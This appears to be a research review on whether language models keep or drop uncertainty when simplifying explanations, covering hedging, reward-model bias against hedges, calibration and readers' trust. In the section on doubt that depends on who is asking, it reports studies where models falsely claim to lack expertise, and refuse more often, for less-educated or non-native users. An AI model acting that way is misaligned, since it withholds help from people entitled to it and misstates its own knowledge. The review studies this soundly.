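The table can't show how much of the gap is due to age. Of the three teenagers, only the novice mentions smoking, while the 40-year-old novice has smoked a pack a day for 15 years. A model might mention medicines more readily to a heavy smoker of any age. Caution about minors also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro named a medicine in 37 percent of its answers to 21-year-olds but 75 percent of its answers to 68-year-olds, since the Task Force's advice for adults covers both ages. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, nearly all of the change comes between ages 16 and 21, which fits caution about minors. Developers' rules for young users may contribute to that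 caution.

### Doubt that depends on who is asking

A model can also express too much uncertainty to a reader it takes for a novice. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B a short biography of the user, followed by multiple-choice questions. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education than with no biography. The drop was smaller on school science questions, and for GPT-4 it wasn't statistically significant.

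Claude 3 Opus declined to choose an answer for almost 11 percent of the questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it said the topic seemed outside the user's experience in a small village and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the model answered such questions correctly for other users, although the refusal sounds like doubt about its own knowledge.

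Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, found the same kind of false doubt when the user's background had nothing to do with the question. Given no information about the user, a model correctly answered whether leg strength is related to stability and walking in Parkinson's disease. When told the user was a retired Salvation Army worker, it responded that it lacked the relevant expertise and suggested asking a medical professional. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated self-description had changed whether the model's answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it did not know something it had answered without the description.

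A model could use more uncertain phrases with novices while giving them worse answers. If it tells a novice "I don't have the expertise to answer" but gives an expert the right answer, the statement is untrue, and the novice learns nothing from it about the state of the research.

Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's apparent reading level and authority in tests of three Claude models from 2024. The lowest reading level included personas such as "a young student who likes learning about famous doctors". On yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 31 percent of the time for these readers and 41 percent for advanced ones. But on the same questions it was right more often for low-authority users, such as high-school students preparing for a science fair (49 percent), than for senior experts (45 percent). The lowest-level readers and the low-authority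 users are both young and inexperienced, so youth alone doesn't explain the results. For the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the differences on these questions were only one or two points.

Those biomedical questions could be especially useful for studying uncertainty, because "maybe" is sometimes the right answer. Akpinar and colleagues report overall accuracy but not how often each kind of reader got a "maybe". They had a model record whether answers acknowledged limitations or uncertainty, but charted the results only for trivia questions, which usually have a settled answer. When they discuss reading levels, they describe simpler vocabulary and more examples but don't comment on whether answers acknowledged limitations.

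### Health leaflets at three reading levels

The evidence for patients with different levels of health literacy comes from a small study. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, asked ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R2 to write about osteoporosis for people with low, moderate or high health literacy. They combined each model's answers on six topics into one text per literacy level, for 12 texts in total. Three clinicians scored the texts with DISCERN, a form for rating health information.

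The low-literacy texts scored between 36 and 39 out of 80, and the high-literacy texts between 49 and 52. Explicit statements of uncertainty were rare at every level. On DISCERN's question about uncertainty, 10 of the 12 texts scored no more than 2 out of 5. According to the paper's abstract, all the texts lacked such statements, which is slightly stronger than the paper's table supports. The models left out most of the uncertainty even for the most literate readers, so the study provides little evidence about whether simplifying removes it. The gap between the total scores doesn't show that it does, because much of that gap could reflect the amount of detail about treatments, which the researchers had requested only for the high-literacy readers.

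ChatGPT-5 did much better on the same DISCERN question in the study of fasting and kidney disease, a topic with far less evidence. Osteoporosis has established guidelines, so a model may present the advice as settled even where it isn't. The requests also differed. Miao and colleagues asked for general educational material that was "accurate, comprehensive, and clearly structured" and didn't ask for uncertainty.

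The low-literacy texts were also less complete. On a separate check against clinical guidelines, they averaged 12.5 points out of 18, while the high-literacy texts averaged 14.1. Most of the lost points were for leaving out information, such as the names of medicines, rather than for false statements. Plain wording doesn't explain all of the difference, since ChatGPT-4o's low-literacy text wasn't very plain, with a readability grade above 10.

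Miao and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they had so few texts. They report that 83 percent of the low-literacy texts and 67 percent of the high-literacy texts covered the risks of treatment poorly, but neither percentage is possible with four texts at each level. They also date the answers to March 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5. These errors are a reason not to rely on small differences between the levels, but the shortage of uncertainty statements is large enough to be believable.

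### Explain it like I'm five

An experiment on word definitions comes closer to isolating the effect of a simple style. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English nouns with more than one common meaning, such as "bat". They used an ordinary request, a request for a definition "in simple language", and a request to explain the word "like I am 5 years old". The prompts contained no biography, so the models weren't reacting to a user's job, health or smoking history.

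A good answer could list every meaning. An answer that didn't could still warn the reader by mentioning that there were other meanings or by asking which one the reader wanted. The table shows the percentage of answers that included such a warning.

| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Like I am 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 78 | 23 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 8 | 0 |
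| Llama 4 Maverick | 60 | 26 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 23 | 5 | 1 |

The models didn't make up for this by listing the meanings. More than 90 percent of the ordinary definitions gave at least two meanings, but only 9 to 33 percent of the definitions for a five-year-old did. When GPT-4o mini defined "bat" in simple terms, it mentioned only the animal.

The difference between the ordinary and simple columns is more informative, because those requests differ only in the words "in simple language". The child's version also changes "What is the definition of" to "Explain", which may itself prompt an answer that gives only one meaning. GPT-4o mini judged the answers and agreed with a human reader about the warnings 86 percent of the time, which is good enough to trust drops of this size.

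A five-year-old who asks about bats probably wants to hear about the animal. Ellinger and colleagues accept that a simple answer may cover fewer meanings but argue that it should still mention that others exist. A child can easily understand "Bat can mean other things too." The models could also do better in simple language. When they were reminded in one sentence that some words have several meanings, many more of their child-style definitions were complete.

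The experiment measured uncertainty about which meaning the reader intended, not uncertainty in scientific evidence. A model that leaves out the second meaning of "bat" might still tell a child that scientists aren't sure why the dinosaurs died out. Even so, the result conflicts with the more reassuring rewriting tests, in which models usually kept the level of certainty when they simplified sentences about X-rays. The source sentences in those tests already contained the doubt, whereas a model defining a word has to add the warning about other meanings itself. A chatbot answering a question asked in plain words has to do much the same.

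### Tests with children in mind

Benchmarks for explanations aimed at children have mostly measured things other than uncertainty. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's answers to "why" questions, written for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Participants guessed the intended level of each explanation correctly about half the time, compared with 79 percent for explanations that the researchers had collected from the web. Many of GPT-4's answers seemed to suit high-school readers whatever level was requested. A test that compares a "child" answer with an "expert" one may therefore find little change in uncertainty because the model barely changed the explanation. The study scored fit and readability, not caveats, and all its participants were adults.

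Work with real pupils has a similar gap. *Children's Expectations, Engagement, and Evaluation of an LLM-enabled Spherical Visualization Platform* (2026) describes a classroom where children asked a model questions. Some answers were too difficult for them to understand, with distances in light-years and numbers such as "billions of billions". That difficulty doesn't show whether the answers accurately conveyed how much scientists know.

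Training a model only on children's material doesn't seem to teach it to express uncertainty about topics outside that material. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model trained only on material suitable for elementary school, which gave simple, correct answers about magnets and gravity. When the researchers asked about topics beyond its training, such as DNA, it gave confident but wrong explanations built from familiar ideas. This model lacked the knowledge to answer, though, while a commercial chatbot usually has more knowledge than it includes in an answer for a child.

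*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes a child-safety benchmark that tests whether a model keeps to its safety boundaries when a simulated child asks follow-up questions. The child asks for simpler explanations, keeps asking "why?", and may claim to have heard something different from a friend or a video. Such follow-ups could also lead a model to drop its caveats, so the same conversations could be used to check whether it still says "scientists don't know yet" when asked for a simpler answer a third time.

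## Why would a model sound surer than its evidence?

Models add certainty even when they only paraphrase, so a request for simple words can't be the only cause. They may drop hedges to save space, copy the confident style of science news, or avoid sounding unsure because of their training. Belem and colleagues tested several possible causes on the rewrites they studied and found little support for two of them. Most of the evidence on the other causes is indirect, because it comes from models answering questions rather than rewriting a text.

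### Shorter text

Models may drop hedges when they shorten a text. Belem and colleagues used a regression to predict which rewrites would sound more certain than their source, adjusting for change in length, similarity in meaning and which model did the rewriting. Shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty (coefficient −0.96). But newspaper-style rewrites still gained more than paraphrases after these adjustments (coefficient 0.74), so length explains only part of the difference.

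They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length. In the news task, several models still raised the certainty of about 45 to 55 percent of these sentences. The average for all news rewrites was 40 percent, so keeping the length the same didn't prevent the problem.

An equal word count doesn't prove that a model cut nothing, though. It could have deleted "these results suggest that" to make room for four words of vivid detail.

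### Random wording and the model's own view

Firmer wording seems to be the most probable output of the models Belem and colleagues tested, rather than an accident of random word choice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then usually picks at random from the likelier ones. In the zero-temperature test mentioned earlier, the models always took the most probable word. That should have reduced the problem if random choice were the cause, but the problem grew by 9 to 20 percent, depending on the model, mostly through rises in certainty.

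A model might also strengthen claims it agrees with and weaken those it disputes. The researchers asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how firmly, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and in the opposite direction from the one predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean that the claims a model supported most firmly always gained the most certainty. The test assumes that a model can report its own view accurately, which is doubtful.

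This test does not rule out a related explanation. A claim about vitamin D resembles thousands of sentences in a model's training data, so the model may use a familiar, firmer phrasing whether or not it would endorse the claim. There is no familiar phrasing for a shadow on one patient's lung. Belem and colleagues suggest this is one reason scientific findings changed more than X-ray sentences did. A simpler possible reason is that the science instruction banned copying phrases.

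### The style of science news

In one of the news rewrites, the source sentence began "These studies provide evidence that" and claimed that growth factors can make certain amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version "Scientists have discovered that". GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that", and it generally stayed close to the source's verbs and voice. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of certainty distortion was 27 percentage points higher in news writing than in paraphrasing, while GPT-5.4 nano's was only 7 points higher. We would expect this difference if much of the extra certainty came from newspaper phrasing.

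But if models learned from journalists to raise certainty, they have taken the habit further. They also do it in paraphrases, where nobody has asked for a newspaper style, and their news versions changed certainty more often than the journalists' own.

Genre could also help a model keep its uncertainty. Radiologists have set phrases for different degrees of doubt, and academic writers hedge by convention. The effect of asking for plain language may therefore depend on which kind of plain writing the model imitates. Cochrane's plain-language summaries often use "may" and "probably", while a children's encyclopedia mostly states facts without hedging. Asking a model to explain the same finding in both styles would be an easy test.

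### What reward models prefer

Developers may also have trained models to sound sure without meaning to. A common way to build a chatbot has four steps:

1. Developers train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.
2. They train it further on examples of good responses to instructions.
3. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. From these choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score any response.
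4. The chatbot writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring wording more likely.

In the usual design, the difference between two scores corresponds to a predicted probability that people would prefer response A to response B:

> P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is 50 percent. If the first leads by two points, the chance is 88 percent. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the chatbot trained on those scores will learn to hedge less, even though nobody intended that.

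Zhou and colleagues found this bias against hedging early, in an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with answers phrased in 30 ways. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Readers in their trivia experiment relied on plain answers about as much as on confident ones, so a chatbot that learns to write plainly will still sound sure.

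By the formula, the gap between the plain and hedged averages implies that people would choose the plain answer more than 99 percent of the time. The people whose choices trained the reward model had a much weaker preference. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.0 percent of the texts these people rejected and 4.5 percent of those they chose. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. The reward model appears to have greatly exaggerated a mild dislike of hedges, although a hedge is also less useful in an answer about a capital city than in most of the texts people compared.

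Zhou and colleagues also found that, in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, versions that hadn't been through the fourth step used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while versions that had been through it did the opposite. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Reward models still show a bias against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the OpenAssistant model and the leader of a public ranking. It compared answers beginning "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one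 fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

The way reward models score length may also discourage caveats. The old OpenAssistant model gave higher scores to long answers, a well-known fault that developers have since tried to remove. Fein and colleagues found that this correction had gone too far in several newer reward models, which were less likely to choose the correct solution to school maths problems when it was wordy. A caveat could therefore lower a response's score both by expressing doubt and by adding words.

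This makes preference training a plausible cause, but neither team tested rewrites of a source. The hedges in their tests expressed the speaker's doubt about its own answer, whereas "the trial suggests" expresses doubt about the evidence, and a reward model might not penalise that. The public reward models may also differ from those that the large companies use. Belem and colleagues list preference training as a hypothesis they haven't tested.

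### Readability scores

A developer who wants simple text may ask a model to reach a certain readability grade. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, one of the most widely used, is:

> grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"The drug lowers blood pressure" has five words and seven syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 7/5 − 15.59, or about 2.9. The same calculation for some more cautious versions gives this:

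| Text | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | 5 | 7 | 2.9 |
| The drug may lower blood pressure. | 6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| The drug probably lowers blood pressure. | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |
| It is possible that the drug lowers blood pressure. | 9 | 13 | 5.0 |
| The drug may lower blood pressure. The studies were small. | 10 | 13 | 1.7 |

Adding "may" makes the sentence score as slightly easier, because a one-syllable word lowers the average number of syllables per word. "It is possible that" raises the reading level by about two grades, and "probably" raises it by three and a half. The differences would be much smaller on a full page, where one word hardly affects the average, but they show which hedges the formula rates as easier. A model that replaces "probably" with "may" to reach a target reading level would misreport a GRADE rating by making the evidence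 sound weaker.

A caveat raises the reading grade when it lengthens a sentence or uses long words, but a caveat in its own short sentence can lower the grade, as in the last row. A model with a readability target therefore has a reason to reword a caveat but seldom to delete it. Readability targets also can't explain Belem and colleagues' results, because their instructions didn't include one.

### Judging confidence and putting it into words

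When someone asks a question without supplying a document, the model has no source text whose hedges it can copy. It has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and then express that in words, and it can fail at either step.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence as a number. Across six sets of questions, their stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time.

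The size of the error depended on how difficult the task was. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers told the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also had to estimate the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers could check these estimates against American life tables.

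| How close the guess had to be | Average stated chance (%) | Actual chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year (hard) | 34.2 | 9.6 |
| Within 20 years (easy) | 80.5 | 92.0 |

The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. People make the same mistake, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder. This is the opposite of what someone relying on a chatbot's caveats needs, since caveats matter most on hard questions.

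The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the life expectancy questions, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated an average confidence of 53.5 percent, close to the true figure of 54.2 percent. The other six stated 66.5 percent, when the true figure was 52.8 percent. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence better to the difficulty of the questions. Their training data may have included the life tables, but the result still suggests that poor self-knowledge is a weaker explanation for newer models than for older ones.

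A model can give a sensible estimate of its confidence when asked and still sound equally sure of everything it writes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) counted the hedges that models used without being asked to, and found them in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. A hedge was a useful warning, but about three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. Of 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. The models that defined "bat" for a five-year-old without mentioning its other meanings made a similar mistake.

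Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in numbers. They used short factual questions and trained a small model to convert hedges into confidence scores. The table shows how often a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Chance is 50 percent, and a refusal to answer counts as zero confidence.

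| Model | Ordinary wording (%) | Told to hedge when unsure (%) | Stated as a number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 53 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 82 | 49 |

GPT-5's confidence numbers contained information about its errors that its wording didn't. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were useless, but its wording became informative once the researchers told it to hedge when unsure. So a model may be able to tell that it might be wrong even when its answer contains no hedges.

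Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the wording step on its own by supplying the numbers. They gave nine models 100 simulated predictions of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. Each model chose one phrase from a list of seven to describe how likely the event was, and one from a second list of seven to describe how uncertain the prediction was. The researchers scored how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, with 1 as a perfect score, and took points off for phrases a model never used.

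GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the numbers. Giving them the summary statistics didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with the wording rather than the arithmetic.

The uncertainty test may have been too harsh. GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57 when it was scored against the variance of the predictions instead. The simulated predictions also didn't differ much in uncertainty. For an event with about a 50 percent chance, their standard deviation ranged from roughly 2 to 7 percentage points. "Somewhat certain" could reasonably describe that whole range, so a model would have had little reason to choose "completely uncertain".

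If models do default to phrases that express middling certainty, they will overstate weak evidence and understate strong evidence. That could blur the difference between "probably" and "may", but it can't explain why most of the smaller models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

### Asking for a short or direct answer

People who want a simple explanation often want a short one too. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, found that most models made up more information and repeated more misinformation when told to be concise. Correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it, which may be one reason. Other models graded the answers, and such graders tend to favour long ones, so the researchers checked 50 concise and 50 ordinary answers by hand. They found three grading mistakes in each group, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out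 a modest bias.

More capable models may also follow instructions to be brief more closely. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for a brief answer shortened large models' responses by 60 percent and small models' by 15 percent. For multiple-choice questions, the instruction allowed one sentence of explanation, which left little room for a caveat.

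Demanding a direct answer has a more obvious effect on hedging. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's experiment, put 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each question had three versions. One invited caveats, one added nothing, and one added the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini rated the hedging in the answers from 0 to 4.

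| Type of question | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Matters of fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The demand forbids qualifiers, so the drop in them mainly shows that the models follow instructions. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, and a question such as whether remote work is better than office work involves values as well as evidence. The factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, were easy and left almost nothing to hedge.

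In one of the 900 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that eating meat is unethical, then added, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading."

### Which causes are specific to simplifying?

Of the causes considered here, only a readability target is specific to simplifying, and it is a weak reason to cut a hedge. Shortening, borrowing the style of a genre and pressure for a direct answer are separate causes, but they often accompany simplifying. When someone asks for "the short version in plain English", the request for brevity is more likely to remove the caveats than the request for plain English.

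A model can sound surer than its evidence because of preference training, trouble judging its own accuracy, or trouble putting uncertainty into words. All three can affect any answer, including one written for a specialist, but trouble judging its own accuracy matters mainly when the model answers without a source.

This division fits the X-ray results, but the safeguards in the instruction to simplify may also explain them. The risk should be greatest when someone asks a hard question, supplies no source, and wants a short, simple, direct answer. Nearly all of these causes then apply.

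## What do lay readers make of uncertainty stated in simple words?

Keeping a "may" in a simple explanation helps only if readers notice it and understand it roughly as the writer meant it. In parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States, a plain statement of how sure the researchers were helped people judge weak evidence, though most of the American participants still chose the wrong answer. Other experiments suggest that such statements seldom reduce trust in the source by much. They can reduce trust in the claim itself, which is often appropriate.

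### Plain wording and GRADE wording

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, tested six summaries of a real trial of whether wearing glasses lowers the chance of catching COVID-19. They randomly assigned one summary to each of 497 adults in Norway and 730 in the United States who didn't regularly wear glasses, and analysed the answers of 452 and 543 respectively. Two summaries described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE wording, two used everyday phrases such as "not very confident", and two used neither. One summary in each pair also gave a margin of error, a range around the estimated effect.

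The researchers then asked the readers how sure they were about the effect of glasses. The table gives the percentage who chose "mixed but more unsure than sure", the answer the researchers considered correct.

| Statement about certainty | US, no margin of error | US, with margin | Norway, no margin of error | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| GRADE wording | 32.9 | 21.8 | 42.3 | 48.0 |
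| Plain wording | 37.4 | 27.8 | 52.6 | 36.7 |

Across both countries, plain wording without a margin of error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.82 (95% CI 1.16 to 2.88) compared with no statement. GRADE wording had no clear effect. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that plain wording works better. Still, everyday phrases did at least as well as the official ones, which is a good sign for simple explanations.

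Adding the margin of error to the plain version seems to have cancelled the gain. More readers then answered "very unsure", perhaps because two statements of doubt sounded worse than one. Counting that answer as a mistake is a little harsh, because the question asked how sure the readers themselves were, and someone who feels very unsure about glasses after reading about one trial hasn't obviously misunderstood the trial.

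A simpler question was whether "not enough is known to be sure". In the United States, the plain version raised agreement from 67 to 89 percent. In Norway, 81 percent agreed even without any statement about certainty, and plain wording made no difference. None of the versions helped people understand how uncertain the harms were.

Most readers couldn't interpret the margin of error. When the researchers asked readers to pick the matching statement from a list of four, 27 percent of those who had seen the margin chose correctly, close to the rate expected from random guessing. They weren't simply guessing, since only 2 percent of those who hadn't seen the margin chose the same statement. But fewer than 5 percent of those who hadn't seen it answered "don't know", the only correct answer for them.

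Reading about the uncertainty also changed what some people intended to do. In Norway, 23 percent of those who read no statement about uncertainty said they would wear glasses or recommend them during a surge of infections. Plainly worded statements of uncertainty lowered that share by 14 to 19 percentage points.

These readers probably paid more attention than most. Holst and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes or failed an attention check, and for these and other reasons they excluded a quarter of the American participants. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer on a phone might take in less of the same sentence.

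### How people read "likely" and "may"

People attach different probabilities to the same word. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, cite research in which people gave "perhaps" a wide range of probabilities but agreed more closely on "almost no chance".

Readers interpret words such as "likely" more accurately when a number accompanies them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent. David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's phrases in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

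A number can replace "may" when a drug's chance of success is known, as in "It helps about 3 in 10 people." If the evidence itself is weak, readers need a sentence about that instead, such as "The studies were small, so we aren't sure it works."

Readers don't notice some hedges. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), people who read that British unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no more uncertain than people who read "by 116,000" did. Putting "around" before a migration figure didn't make it seem more uncertain either. A summary that keeps "estimated" from its source would do well in a count of hedges, but its readers might not notice any uncertainty.

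Readers also had trouble judging how much uncertainty there was. A figure that could be "slightly higher or lower" seemed about as uncertain to them as one that could be "a lot higher or lower". Doubling the width of a numerical range made no clear difference either. Each person saw only one version, and most people don't know whether a range of 142,000 is wide for an unemployment figure. Readers might do better comparing two claims in the same text. Still, the result is discouraging for GRADE wording, which relies on readers noticing the difference between "probably" and "may".

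### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, van der Bles and colleagues compared a figure given alone with one accompanied by either a numerical range or a vague statement, such as that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the pooled effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

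| Effect compared with a bare figure | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The vague statement reduced trust more than the range did, but it also gave readers less information. For the number of unemployed people, the range showed that the estimate might be off by about 5 percent, while "somewhat higher or lower" left readers to imagine the size of the error. Lower trust in the figure isn't necessarily bad, either. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that if people hadn't realised an unemployment figure was an estimate, trusting it a little less is a reasonable response.

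They also tested a numerical range on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about the British labour market answered a short survey. Some had read that unemployment rose to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". These readers thought the figure slightly less certain than readers of the ordinary version did, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much.

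The same pattern held during the pandemic. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

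A range may preserve trust partly because some readers ignore it. In a second experiment by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in Britain, giving a range for the number of daily deaths didn't lower trust, but it didn't make the number seem more uncertain either.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with an average effect close to zero. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies had found no effect. Only seven were free of major methodological problems, but those seven also showed no overall effect. Most of the studies used invented sources, so they can't show how people would react to a doctor or a chatbot they already rely on.

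An average can hide differences between kinds of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Admitting gaps in knowledge made the information very slightly more credible (d = 0.09, again in standard deviations). Reporting disagreement among scientists (d = −0.12) or technical uncertainty, such as error ranges (d = −0.15), made attitudes very slightly less favourable.

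Disagreement among experts looks like the riskiest kind of uncertainty to mention. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe research on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the source less when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. "Scientists don't know yet" may reduce trust less than "scientists disagree", though a model should use whichever is true.

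Telling people that the evidence is poor can also reduce trust. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence tended to assume it was high. When they learned that it was low, they trusted the information less and were less likely to act on it. This is a strong argument for keeping such statements in a simple summary, since readers tend to assume the evidence is good without them.

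Trust can also suffer later if a firm claim turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had announced. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the first announcement had mentioned uncertainty. The original paper, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, notes that the uncertain announcement combined a range with an explanation, so the researchers couldn't tell which had helped. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues also report that admitting uncertainty protects trust when findings change. They tested this on 800 people, using a fictitious statement about vaccines and heart inflammation.

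### The case for fewer caveats

A cautious message may reach fewer people. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score the uncertainty of about 2.2 million Twitter posts about research. When the same user's posts differed by one standard deviation in uncertainty, the more uncertain post got about 4 percent fewer retweets. Users whose posts were more uncertain on average got about 10 percent fewer, though these users may have differed from others in other ways too.

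The model's certainty scores were rough. The researchers asked people to rate the 50 posts that the model rated most certain and the 50 it rated least certain. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was only 0.42, even though the posts came from the extremes.

In an experiment with 292 people, Stavrova and colleagues found that participants were also less willing to share uncertain messages (d = 0.22) and trusted them less (d = 0.39). ChatGPT had written both versions of each message, and it exaggerated both the certainty and the uncertainty. One original post said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. The certain version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" the effect, and the uncertain one said the probiotic "might potentially" have it. The experiment didn't compare an ordinary "may" with an ordinary flat statement, which are usually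 the options when a model simplifies a text.

Even if a single "may" reduces sharing a little, this matters more to a press office than to a patient. Someone who asks a chatbot about a scan needs to know how sure the radiologist was.

A more serious objection is that too many caveats can make the main point hard to find. The glasses trials give this some support, because adding a margin of error to the plain version made readers more inclined to think that almost nothing was known. Caveats also take up space, and people may not read them in a long text. But this objection applies to using several caveats, and for many findings one clear sentence about the evidence would be enough.

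### Does easy reading make people too sure?

Simple wording may itself make readers overconfident. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. In their 2017 study, laypeople read both science articles written for the public and articles written for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgment of them. They were also less aware of how much they depended on experts.

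Popular articles often contain fewer caveats, which could explain some of that confidence. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the group had found a similar effect in earlier experiments that varied how easy health arguments were to understand. If ease alone has this effect, a simple text may need to state its uncertainty more clearly than a difficult one to leave readers equally cautious.

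In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) studied how readers respond to simple summaries written by AI. Across three studies, 593 people each read summaries of three research papers at different levels of difficulty. The hardest version used sentences from the paper itself. A science writer wrote the simpler versions for the first study, GPT-3 wrote them for the second, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them for the third.

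People who had never heard of the topic felt more confident that they understood the simplest version than the sentences from the paper. In the first two studies, the difference was more than a point on a five-point scale. The simplest versions contained less than half of the information in those sentences. The researchers didn't test what people had understood, so these readers may have been overconfident, or they may have understood a short text well.

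In the third study, August and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain details instead of removing them. Its simplest summaries kept 98 percent of the information but averaged 1,005 words, about twice the length of the hardest version. Readers new to the topic still found them easier, but by only about a third of a point, compared with about one and a half points in the first two studies. Summaries that kept only the main limitation would be much shorter, but the study didn't test them.

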